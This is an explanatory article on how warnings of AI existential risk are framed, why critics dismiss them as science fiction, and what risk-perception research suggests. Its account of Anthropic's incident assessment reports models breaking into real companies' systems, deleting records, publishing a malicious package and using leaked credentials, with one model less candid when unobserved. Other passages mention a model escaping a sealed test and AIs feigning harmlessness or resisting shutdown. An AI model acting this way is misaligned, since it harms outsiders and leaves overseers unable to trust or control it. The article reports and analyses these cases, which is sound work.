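# Which warnings about AI risk are dismissed as science fiction, and why

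## The warnings and the ways they are dismissed

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to need human thought, such as writing programs or proving theorems. Some people who build or study AI warn that far more capable versions could kill everyone, or leave people alive with no say in what happens next. Researchers call the chance of either outcome existential risk. People often dismiss the warning as science fiction.

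The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined existential risk by how many people a disaster affects and how severely. A fatal car crash kills its victim but affects few others, while a thinner ozone layer affects the whole world but is something the world can cope with. An existential risk is a global threat that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or drastically and permanently reduce its potential. The definition therefore includes some futures in which humanity survives. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) lists several, including one in which civilisation reaches technical maturity with a terrible flaw it can never fix.

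The usual AI example short of extinction is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's command. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, a law-firm summary of an expert assessment, this could happen if systems learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is. People in the debate often give their own estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe as a percentage, which they call p(doom).

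### Four versions of the warning

The version most people know from films is the malice framing, in which people build a powerful machine that comes to hate or fear them or want to rule them, then attacks and wins. A military computer network does this in the Terminator films. The weak step is the motive, because nobody has a good account of why software would come to hate anyone. People who warn about AI have long said so themselves. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues called the robot rebellion "the stuff of science fiction" and mocked the idea that AIs would resent their low rank in the tribe as a primate might.

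One warning is that an AI could kill people out of indifference. In this account an AI has some goal, and it hardly matters which. Most goals are easier to reach with more energy, raw material and computing power, so a capable AI has a reason to acquire them. Humans need the same things to live. If the AI can take what it wants, people die as a side effect, much as animals lose their habitat to a building site. By the same reasoning, the AI has a motive to stay switched on, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues add that an unsafe AI might therefore act harmless until it was strong enough not to need to. Yudkowsky had already summarized the argument in 2008: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but it can use your atoms for something else.

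The argument assumes that advanced AIs will tend to maximise something. An AI that wants as much of a thing as possible can always use more resources, but one with a modest goal that it can finish has much less reason to seize the planet. A critic can therefore reject this assumption while accepting every other step.

A misspecification framing starts earlier, with the people who set the goal. They can only give the machine an instruction or a training signal that stands in for what they want. The machine gets better at satisfying the stand-in, even where it differs from what they want, and the more power the machine has, the more harm the difference does. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence, an AI far beyond the best human minds, that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device to solve it, killing the person who asked the question.

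His better-known example, from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), is a superintelligence whose sole aim is to make paperclips. It converts the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. People usually cite the example to illustrate indifference, but it illustrates misspecification just as well, because Bostrom traces the disaster to well-meaning programmers who made a big mistake in designing the goal. The silly goal that resulted is lethal because the superintelligence is indifferent to everything else.

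The argument about competition doesn't have to start with a strange machine. Suppose two companies are building similar systems and safety testing takes six months. Each would most like to skip testing while its rival tests, and least like to test while its rival skips. Both would rather that everyone tested than that no one did. But whatever the rival does, skipping looks better, so both skip. Rival states can fall into the same trap. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned of an arms race won by whoever gives up the most safety for speed, and they doubted that anyone could enforce a restrictive treaty when the gains from AI were so large. They also warned that if AIs compete under evolutionary pressure, the ones that survive will be those that spend resources on copying themselves instead of supporting people.

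The pressure on rival companies to skip the tests depends on what they believe. If both thought that skipping the tests would probably kill them too, neither would want to skip. The framing is most persuasive to people who think that developers underrate the danger or expect somebody else to run the risk anyway. It also doesn't specify what eventually causes the harm, so people who use it usually fill that in from one of the other stories.

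### A documented case without malice

All four versions concern machines more powerful than any now in use. But a recent, well-documented case shows AI systems doing harm without any sign of hostility. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which its AI model Claude broke into the computer systems of real organisations.

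The incidents happened during hacking exercises in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error in environments built by an outside partner left the real internet open. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, mistook a real company for its fictional target because the names were similar, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5, which went to the greatest lengths, decided to plant a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. It spent most of its session trying to register an account, at one point looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's live database.

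In its first report, in July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure, because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. By September it had changed its mind and identified two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a readiness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, out of context, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had explicitly labelled evidence as real in its reasoning in about 1% of its actions. When researchers replayed the episode with stronger hints that the target was real, the model mentioned the possibility more often but carried on at about the same rate. Telling the model outright that the host was on the public internet did stop the upload by its original route.

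Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between models and no attempt to conceal evidence of what they had done. The last finding is narrower than it may sound, because Mythos 5 was not equally candid in all conditions. Asked during replays whether it might be doing real harm, it admitted the possibility in 27% of answers when told that the question was private and in 13% otherwise. Anthropic was also examining its own products, and the independent evaluator METR had not yet carried out its investigation. The damage was small compared with an existential catastrophe. The case supports one step of the argument, that a system can harm outsiders simply by continuing with its task, but it is not evidence about whether any system could become powerful enough to take over.

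### What framing is

A writer could tell the Mythos 5 story accurately in several ways. One account might focus on the outsiders whose systems were only a means to an end, and another on the prompt, which never listed which systems were in bounds. An account about competition might focus on Anthropic's choice between two versions of the model. It chose the one trained without certain exercises in accepting limits, partly because its staff found that version much more usable, and later judged the choice a mistake. Anthropic attributes the mistake to imperfect information, not competition. Only an account about malice would have to invent a motive.

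Framing means presenting an issue so that some of its aspects stand out, which can change how people judge it. In equivalence framing, one of two practices called framing, the wording changes but the facts stay the same. For example, when reminded of the rules immediately before its next step, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays. It is equally true that it carried on in 10%. If readers of the two versions form different opinions, the wording caused the difference.

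Emphasis framing stresses different facts. Someone who reads about racing companies learns something that a reader of the paperclip story does not, and may have good reason to reach a different opinion. The four versions of the AI warning differ in emphasis, so an experiment that finds one more persuasive cannot show by itself whether that version is better presented or better argued. The versions also differ in the remedies they suggest, which are engineering research for misspecification, rules that bind every developer for competition, and little except shutting the system down for malice.

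### Five things "that's science fiction" can mean

Reframing a warning helps only if the listener objected to the old framing, and "science fiction" can mean at least five different objections, sometimes several at once. The cryptographer Matthew Green, for example, once asked why the AI safety community seemed to split into people with addressable worries about biased content and people "who saw Terminator too many times". He was suggesting that the second group's fears come from a film, that its members are a little foolish, and that the useful work lies elsewhere.

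Some people dismiss a warning as impossible because they think machines will never have the abilities it assumes. Describing the AI's motives in softer language doesn't answer this objection. A reply has to address what machines can do and why their abilities would stop just below the dangerous level.

*It will not happen soon.* The roboticist Rodney Brooks accepts that human-level AI is possible in principle, and says he would never have gone into the field otherwise, but he thinks it is much further away than many pundits do. Answering him therefore requires evidence about the pace of progress and how long precautions take to prepare, rather than proof that such AI is possible. Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded much of this objection in 2010. They argued that nobody could be confident such AI would arrive within a few decades, but nobody could rule it out either, and with stakes that high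 it made sense to prepare.

*Other problems matter more.* A person can accept some chance of catastrophe and still put present harms first. The best-known reply is a calculation by Bostrom. He estimates that if a billion people can live on Earth at any time for another billion years, about 10 million billion lives are still to come. Cutting the risk of losing them by one millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. The arithmetic is correct, but it counts every possible future life as fully as a present one, and it won't persuade someone who rejects that premise or distrusts tiny probabilities. It may be easier to point to precautions that address both concerns. Anthropic believes that properly isolated test environments would have prevented its incidents, and people who don't believe in superintelligence can also see the value of that precaution.

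*The story sounds like a film.* Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, took up Green's question and answered that people judge unfamiliar dangers by whatever examples come easily to mind. History offers very few cases of a new technology threatening to end the world, so both experts and the public turn to fiction. Resemblance to a film is not evidence for or against a claim, so the sensible reply is to drop the film and describe the mechanism. The indifference framing was meant to do this. It only partly avoids the problem, since a planet of paperclip factories is a strange picture too, and in 2009 the anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy* reprinted Bostrom's paper.

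*The messenger is not to be trusted.* *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on Slate Star Codex, a blog widely read among people worried about AI, describes how the objection shifted once well-known figures had voiced the worry. Critics now allowed that some academics and businesspeople believed it, but no "real experts in the field". Better arguments from the same people do little to answer this objection. A different speaker might help, or evidence that listeners can check for themselves. The Anthropic assessment is awkward evidence here, because a suspicious reader may see a company's admission that its product is dangerously capable as advertising.

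### What a message can change

Even a warning that gets past all five objections may not change much, because people can be persuaded in some ways and not others. Perceived risk is how likely or serious people say a danger is. Salience is how high they rank it among the problems they care about. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten may still name rents or hospitals as the country's most important problem. Support for a policy can be high where salience is low, since agreeing with a proposed law in a questionnaire requires no sacrifice. Willingness to act means giving something up, such as an evening, a donation or a vote that would otherwise have gone to another candidate.

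AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a small, informal poll, found a median p(doom) of 11% among American respondents. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised the estimates more than arguments about dangerous new agents. The figures don't show whether respondents kept thinking about AI afterward, which would have to be measured separately.

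A message can also backfire, meaning it has the opposite of its intended effect, such as lowering concern about AI or trust in the person giving the warning. Suppose 40 in 100 people who haven't read a message are worried about AI. If 40 in 100 of those who have read it are worried, the message had no effect. If only 30 are, it backfired, provided the groups are large enough for the gap not to be chance. Telling these results apart requires a comparison group, because a reader who scoffs at a leaflet may have scoffed at AI risk before reading it. The same message can also succeed on one measure and backfire on another, as when a frightening story leaves its audience more worried about AI but less inclined to believe the person who told it.

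## Who calls AI risk science fiction in public debate

### Overpopulation on Mars

In early 2015 a reporter brought up Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings that AI might wipe out humanity in an interview with Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. Ng had previously taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google. In the interview, which Splinter published as *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. His reasoning was that people might one day overcrowd Mars, but nobody could usefully do anything about it yet.

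Part of Ng's reply applies only to malicious AI. He saw no way for the software he wrote to "turn evil", and said that few people he talked to thought AI was heading for consciousness. But a system could harm people while pursuing some other goal without being evil or conscious. His argument about timing would apply to any dangerous AI. He thought human-level AI needed very different algorithms, because translation programs had processed nearly all the matched English and Chinese text in existence and still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He put evil AI hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away. The reporter had asked about the next 40 years, and noted that Ng didn't answer.

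Ng's joke was about evil machines, but it soon became a reason not to worry about very capable AI of any kind. Fortune (2016) reported a version about "killer robots", in which Ng added that others were welcome to start committees on the subject but he didn't want to sit on one. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce AI risk, quoted the line as being about "general AI" and reported that Ng had since changed the place being overcrowded to Alpha Centauri.

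The usual reply was that people should not wait just because superintelligence was far off. According to The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018), Hawking, Bill Gates and others accepted that superintelligence seemed decades away but wanted people to consider the consequences before it was too late. By 2026 some of the best-known sceptics no longer said it was centuries away. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, presumes that machines will become superintelligent eventually, but disputes almost all of the predicted consequences.

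### Officials and company leaders

In 2025, people involved in policy began dismissing AI risk as science fiction. David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, announced in August that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Fortune's (2025) summary, one of his points was that the uncontrollable superintelligence of science-fiction films had not arrived. A few months later, *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'*, in The Western Journal, reported a podcast in which Sacks described a danger he did believe in, AI that lies and rewrites history to suit a political agenda. He still used fiction to explain it, comparing it to a novel instead of a film.

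Jensen Huang has used the label more persistently than anyone else quoted here. He runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that advanced AI runs on. In a podcast in January 2026 he complained that respected people had done a lot of damage with a "science fiction narrative", though TechSpot also reported that he thought it too simplistic to dismiss either side entirely. PC Gamer quoted him conceding that the pessimists said many sensible things. By July he had dropped these concessions. In Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), he told policymakers not to act on stories about the future, because "it's science fiction". He called both the end of humanity and a forecast that AI would destroy half of American jobs "complete nonsense". Huang, at least, applies the label to any alarming prediction that hasn't come true yet, even one about unemployment that doesn't resemble science fiction.

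### The Coxon resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts had 169 million views within days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), an article on a software blog.

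Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI to pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that modern AI builds on, told the BBC that a figure of 10% was "not unreasonable".

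Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. He was worried about losing the race to China, according to Constantin (2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Sacks, by then an outside adviser, told CBS News that the reaction was becoming a panic (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He blamed advocacy campaigns and the media (Rozen, 2026, *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by 'fear-mongering playbook'*). He also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Huang told an interviewer there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030.

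Coxon's warning was about competition. He accused companies of racing, and he didn't describe machines that hate people or want to rule them. Critics treated his warning with the same contempt as warnings of a robot rebellion. The science writer Ball (2026) gave his view in the title *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, and Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". The episode shows that a warning can be dismissed as fantasy even when it doesn't involve an evil machine. It can't show that the competition framing made no difference, because Coxon also claimed that everyone might die by 2030, and a milder claim about the same race might have had a milder reception.

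### No demonstrated mechanism

Ball's first complaint was that nobody explained how the killing would happen. When CNN asked Coxon for a scenario, he cited a recent episode in which an OpenAI model escaped a test that was meant to be sealed and got into the data platform Hugging Face. Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether Coxon had anything more to offer. Ball also cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who objected that engineers had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and that people could have switched it off at any time had they been paying attention.

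Mitchell's points undermine the episode as evidence of a machine beyond human control. They weaken Coxon's main charge less, since a company that neither secures its systems nor monitors them is behaving much as he said companies in a race behave. But careless security is a long way from extinction, and Marcus asks how one would lead to the other. Even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over and could not be unplugged, he writes, somebody would still have to explain how they would kill everyone. He thinks the people who predict this underrate humans and know nothing about war.

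Yudkowsky has long replied with an analogy to chess. A beginner can't say which moves a grandmaster will use to win, but can be sure of losing. This explains why not knowing how an AI would win doesn't prove that we are safe. But chess players start with the same pieces, while an AI would start without an army and would depend on people for electricity and repairs. Marcus wants to know how far better planning could make up for that. Answering him takes a detailed story about machines killing everyone, which looks like science fiction.

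Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, tried to combine argument and fiction in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument chapters say that engineers grow AI systems instead of designing them in detail, and so can't choose the goals that result. The story chapters follow an invented AI that escapes its makers and eventually destroys humanity. Marcus, who reviewed the book for the *Times Literary Supplement*, praised it as entertaining science fiction and as a call to take AI risk seriously, but found its account of extinction weak and unconvincing. He also rejected the argument for several reasons, so cutting the story wouldn't have won him over. He added that the *New York Times* reviewer likened the book to Scientology, which is a criticism of its believers more than its plot.

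*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a dated narrative in which AI takes over AI research while the United States and China race. In one of its two endings, the machines kill nearly everyone. Ali Farhadi, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told the *New York Times* that the forecast didn't seem to rest on scientific evidence. The blogger titotal examined the forecasting model behind the dates and argued that the data didn't support its growth curve. Titotal's objection was more useful because it identified which part of the forecast to fix. It was possible because the forecasters had published their model along with the story, which few other writers of AI catastrophe stories have done.

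### Failed predictions

Critics can also hold a forecast with a published date against the forecaster later. Ball's article includes the claim that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong. Huang makes the same point about Hinton, who once forecast that AI would replace radiologists. In *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, an account of a September interview by Dong Jing (董静), Huang says that AI has instead let hospitals handle more cases, which has raised demand for radiologists.

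That is fair evidence about Hinton's sense of timing, especially on jobs, but weak evidence about whether people could control a much more capable machine. Humanity's survival so far is also weak evidence against Hubinger's estimate. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, so someone who starts by giving 50% to that estimate and 50% to no risk at all should still give Hubinger's estimate 49.7% after a year without catastrophe. More than four years before Coxon's deadline, Sacks announced that the pessimists had been wrong.

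Other critics make nearly the opposite complaint. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. A claim can't be both untestable and refuted, so the two objections must concern different claims. The warning that AI could one day kill everyone has no date by which it could be proved wrong, whereas the prediction that hospitals would need fewer radiologists could be checked and was wrong. People who warn about AI could answer both objections by making more predictions about intermediate steps, such as when a model will first do a given dangerous thing without help, and accepting the results.

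Bareis and colleagues also found that a good part of this literature ties the danger to consciousness or sentience. One author they quote expects AI to develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. Some journal articles, like films, therefore treat machines as people, as the malice framing does. However, the researchers searched only two academic databases, in September 2024, and they note that blogs and books dominate the debate.

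### Hype and self-interest

Critics who agree on little else suspect the motives of people who warn about AI risk. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, thinks talk of extinction suits AI companies. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, reason that if AI stays controllable, profits continue, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter because everyone is dead. Either way, the risk doesn't threaten current earnings, while rules on discrimination or energy use might. Ball adds that alarm can help sell AI, since a technology able to end civilisation must be very powerful. Marcus says investors put in billions more whenever people shout that AI will kill everyone.

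Huang has given more than one account of the companies' motives. In July he suggested that some hoped for regulations that would favour them. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that in September he said he didn't know their motives but that they were really asking for relief from existing laws. These aims conflict, and a claim about hidden motives that fits either one is hard to check. Huang is open to the same suspicion, because Nvidia supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic and would lose from a slowdown. Axios also noted that his good relations with the Trump administration coincided with permission to resume exports of some chips to China.

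Coxon anticipated the charge, writing that the fear was not a marketing stunt and that executives tone it down for the press while saying the same things in private. Ball and Marcus, neither of them an ally, both accept that he and Hubinger are sincere. Marcus also defended Coxon against people who had called him an entry-level employee or, without real evidence, a Democratic operative. Coxon's three years inside the two companies qualified him to report what their staff believe, which is mostly what his posts did. But neither his sincerity nor his experience shows that the staff are right, and Marcus doubts that they know much about the world beyond their technical work.

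*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) contains the most useful reply to the self-interest objection, partly because it concedes that talk of existential risk helps companies shape regulation, recruit staff and attract investment. It also accepts that such talk brings the media more readers, and that well-meaning academics can promote corporate interests by accident. All of this can be true whether the risk is large or zero, so the self-interest objection is a good reason to want evidence that outsiders can check, but it doesn't show that the risk is absent.

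### Distraction from present harms

Ball would rather see laws on fraud, child sexual abuse images, copyright violations and political deepfakes. He cites science policy expert Jack Stilgoe, who has argued that claims about existential threats may obscure real dangers, intentionally or not.

AlgorithmWatch makes the longest version of this argument, and criticises the way long-term risks are calculated more than their resemblance to film plots. Loi and colleagues point out that if future generations count in full, even a 1% chance of affecting them all outweighs any harm to people alive now, including violations of their rights. They also object to probabilities taken from expert surveys about human-level AI, because these collect personal opinions rather than measuring a frequency, as one can with a coin toss. They suggest that a slower route to collapse, in which rights violations weaken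 democracy until societies can't cooperate against any great threat, is about as plausible and gets far less attention from people worried about the distant future. They don't say that long-term risk is imaginary, and their organisation says that it takes such risks seriously.

The objection to counting future generations is strong against Bostrom's arithmetic, described earlier, but it doesn't apply to Hubinger. A 10% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive means 800 million deaths on average, without counting anyone not yet born. The critics' objection about numbers is better founded. Ball remarked that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his figure.

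*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* responds that the two groups overlap more than their quarrel suggests. Both worry about competitive pressure, weak accountability and the difficulty of controlling AI systems, so a rule that holds developers responsible could serve both. According to the paper, they disagree mainly about how likely it is that AI will become uncontrollable, which the critics think negligible for the foreseeable future. Attention to one set of risks also doesn't obviously reduce attention to the other, and researchers have since tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

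Huang also called the warnings a "distraction", as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, but for a different reason. He thinks that fear discourages people from adopting AI and from investing in making it safer. While AlgorithmWatch wants stronger public control over AI companies, Huang wants the authorities to apply existing laws before they rush into new ones. Still, his position is stricter than his dismissals suggest. He told the same interviewer that a lab unable to control its models should not release them, and he supported auditors, according to Dina (2026) in *'Don't ship the product'*.

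### Boundary work

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term boundary work in 1983 for the ways people draw a line between science and non-science to win authority or deny it to others. One of his cases was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who competed for public esteem with both the clergy and practical engineers. Tyndall drew the line differently for each rival, presenting science as useful and tied to facts when competing with the clergy, and as theory pursued for its own sake when competing with the engineers.

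Experience building AI has similarly been used first to support people who dismiss the danger and later to discredit people who warn of it. In 2015 the article about Ng contrasted him, as someone who actually built AI, with Musk and Hawking, who didn't. In 2026 the people raising the alarm build AI themselves, and Ball's article includes the claim that working in the industry makes them less reliable. Neither Ng nor Ball has contradicted himself, but an audience that heard both would be told each time that the relevant experts were the ones who weren't alarmed.

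Huang fits the concept best. He says the warnings have no basis in science, then gives a probability of exactly zero, which he has measured no more than Hubinger has measured his 10%. He also describes safety as purely a matter of engineering and contrasts the labs with Nvidia, which he says puts 80% of its research and development into checking that its products work. This framing makes a chip designer the authority on the question. Bareis and colleagues draw a more conventional line by treating a journal's inclusion in two databases as a sign of rigour.

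Boundary work explains less about critics who name the step they reject. Marcus, for example, goes through the argument premise by premise and would presumably do so no matter who wrote it. The concept also describes what people are doing when they invoke science, not whether they are right. People doing boundary work can be right, as Tyndall was about many things.

People who warn about AI also dismiss some scenarios, as Yudkowsky and colleagues did with the robot rebellion. This tactic can undermine their own warning, because it teaches listeners that resemblance to a film is a good reason to reject a claim, and they then have to ask for an exception. Supporters of the warning also appeal to credentials when it suits them. After the resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC that anyone who ignored the experts on this would have to be a "moron". Ball returned to the subject in October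 in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, and objected to this reliance on credentials. He cited the linguist Emily Bender on how news coverage determines who counts as an expert, and argued that the industry had exploited old stories about intelligent machines to set the terms of debate. In his view, the science fiction helps the companies and it is a mistake to repeat it.

### Counting heads

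Huang is one of the few critics here who use "science fiction" dismissively. Ball prefers "fantasies", AlgorithmWatch writes of speculation, and Marcus meant the phrase partly as a compliment. Many more of these critics dismiss the warnings than use that label, but quotations can't show how common either is among everyone else. Reporters call Huang because he runs the most valuable company in the world, and they print his sharpest phrase. Coxon's 169 million views are the number of times his posts appeared on a screen, including for people who thought them ridiculous. Only surveys, such as a poll from September 2026, can measure how many people share either man's view.

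## Why some dangers feel unreal, according to risk-perception research

Psychologists have studied for decades why people dread some hazards that kill few and worry little about others that kill many. Most of this research dealt with floods, car crashes and nuclear reactors. People who warn about AI now use the findings to explain why so many listeners dismiss their warnings. Each explanation implies a prediction about which of the four framings should work best, but researchers have tested few of these predictions on AI.

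### Dread and the unknown

The psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) summarises a large body of research in which people rated hazards on characteristics such as how new they were, how many people they could kill at once and whether the people exposed had any choice. The characteristics fell into two groups, and ratings within each group tended to rise and fall together. Slovic called the groups dread and the unknown. Hazards high in dread seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly shared. Hazards high in the unknown are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science or slow to show their harm. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

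An AI catastrophe would score high on almost all of these in any of the four framings. The competition framing adds some unfairness, because companies collect the profits while everyone bears the risk. Misspecification sounds more like an engineering fault, which may feel easier to control. These differences are small, and on Slovic's scheme people ought to fear all four versions about as much as a reactor accident.

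Slovic's scheme explains alarm much better than dismissal, because his respondents were rating things they knew existed, such as nuclear power. Dread measures how bad something seems once a person accepts that it is a danger. An imaginary danger could also score high on dread. In one survey that applied Slovic's approach to AI, people's overall opinion of a development was related to how risky and useful they thought it was, but not significantly to how likely they thought it was.

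The characteristics don't fall into the same two groups for every hazard either. *Public health crisis as a stress test* analysed American opinion on COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines for each, using nine of the standard ratings. For two of these four hazards, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third group. Warnings about losing control of AI rely on those two characteristics.

### Examples that come to mind

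People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. In their 1973 test, most people said that R appears more often as the first letter of English words than as the third, because "rope" comes to mind faster than "park". In fact, R is more common in third place. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) describes how the same habit affects estimates of danger. People in one study thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. In a follow-up study, such errors correlated closely with what newspapers reported (0.85 and 0.89).

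Nobody remembers a human extinction, so Yudkowsky expects people to underestimate the chance of one. He also cites research on flood plains, where residents treated the worst recent flood as the worst possible and turned down even subsidised insurance. If people think about AI the same way, incidents that do little damage, like the Mythos 5 break-ins, could reassure them. This extrapolates from floods to AI, however, and people can also present a small incident as a sign of a larger one to come, as Coxon did on CNN with the Hugging Face escape.

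The four framings bring different examples to mind. For malice, anyone can recall a machine that hated people, though only from films. Competition has real examples in arms races and in companies that cut corners to beat a rival. Misspecification has trivial ones, such as any program that did what its user typed instead of what the user meant. The familiar cases of indifference involve people and animals, not machines. Both sides mock the malice framing, though it would be the most convincing of the four if only ease of recall mattered. People evidently keep some track of where an example came from.

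*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by the Seismic Foundation, argues that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after hundreds of experts signed a public statement on the risk in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. The researchers think such cases raise concern because people can picture them easily. They also warn that search data swing with the news and are a poor measure of lasting concern. But the extinction statement was in the news too, so coverage alone doesn't explain the difference.

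### Distance

According to a theory that Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman set out in 2010, people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, that happen to other people, or that may never happen. Remote threats also tend to give people less reason to act now. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, found something similar when they interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, none of them studying science or engineering. The students typically put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. Six said that science fiction was entirely unrealistic and two that it was highly realistic, while most thought it contained a little truth that films had exaggerated.

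Someone who does this can accept the whole argument and still do nothing, much as Ng did with his joke about Mars. If this account is right, the competition framing should work best, because companies are racing now. The indifference and misspecification framings depend on a machine that doesn't exist yet, and the malice framing depends on one that most people have seen only in films.

Critics called Coxon's warning a fantasy despite its close deadline, which counts against a simple version of the theory. A near date doesn't do much to make a warning feel real if the event itself seems hypothetical. Placing a danger far in the future also isn't always a bias. A student who says 150 years may be making a forecast, and an interview can't easily distinguish that from putting off an unpleasant thought.

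DIZH, a Zurich digitalisation research initiative, reported three online experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Respondents worried more about immediate harms such as job losses and discrimination than about speculative AI threats to humanity. That fits the theory, but job loss and extinction differ in familiarity and likelihood as well as timing. A cleaner test would describe the same disaster to everyone and change only the year.

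### Exponential growth

Something that doubles every year grows from 1 to 1,024 in ten years, but extending the first year's growth in a straight line gives only 11. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue series of numbers that grew exponentially. Often two-thirds of the answers were less than a tenth of the correct figure, and explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help. Trippenbach and colleagues add that highly educated people also underestimate exponential growth, including those who know about this bias.

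Some people think exponential growth bias makes forecasts like *AI 2027* feel unrealistic. On their view, progress compounds once AI does AI research, so readers who extend today's progress in a straight line can't see how powerful AI could arrive so soon. If they are right, the bias strengthens the objection that dangerous AI will not come soon. It doesn't favor any of the four framings, because all four assume powerful AI arrives and differ only in what happens afterwards. Campaigners would then do better to show people a graph of past progress than to change the villain in their warnings.

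Underestimating exponential growth is a mistake only if the growth is real. Titotal understood exponential growth but disputed whether *AI 2027* had found a real case of it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite no experiment that separates readers who can't imagine such growth from readers who doubt that it is real.

### Thoughts of death

According to terror management theory, people who think about their own death protect themselves by clinging more tightly to the beliefs and groups that give their lives meaning. In an early experiment, Rosenblatt and colleagues (1989) asked 22 American judges to set bail in an imaginary prostitution case. Judges who had just written about their own death set bail at $455 on average, compared with $50 for the others.

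Trippenbach and colleagues apply the theory to slogans such as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They expect a line like "everyone dies" to catch people's attention and then trigger a defence that makes them dismiss it. By this reasoning, any scenario that ends in death should trigger the same defence, whether the AI kills out of hatred, indifference or obedience to a bad instruction. A scenario that leaves people alive but powerless should trigger a weaker one.

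The evidence for this is weak. Rosenblatt's judges punished a stranger more harshly, which is very different from refusing to believe in a danger. Many Labs 4, a multi-laboratory project published in 2022, failed to reproduce one of the theory's standard results, whether or not the original researchers advised on the design. And death doesn't always repel an audience. Health campaigners have used the subject for decades with some success, and Trippenbach and colleagues themselves count *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a success.

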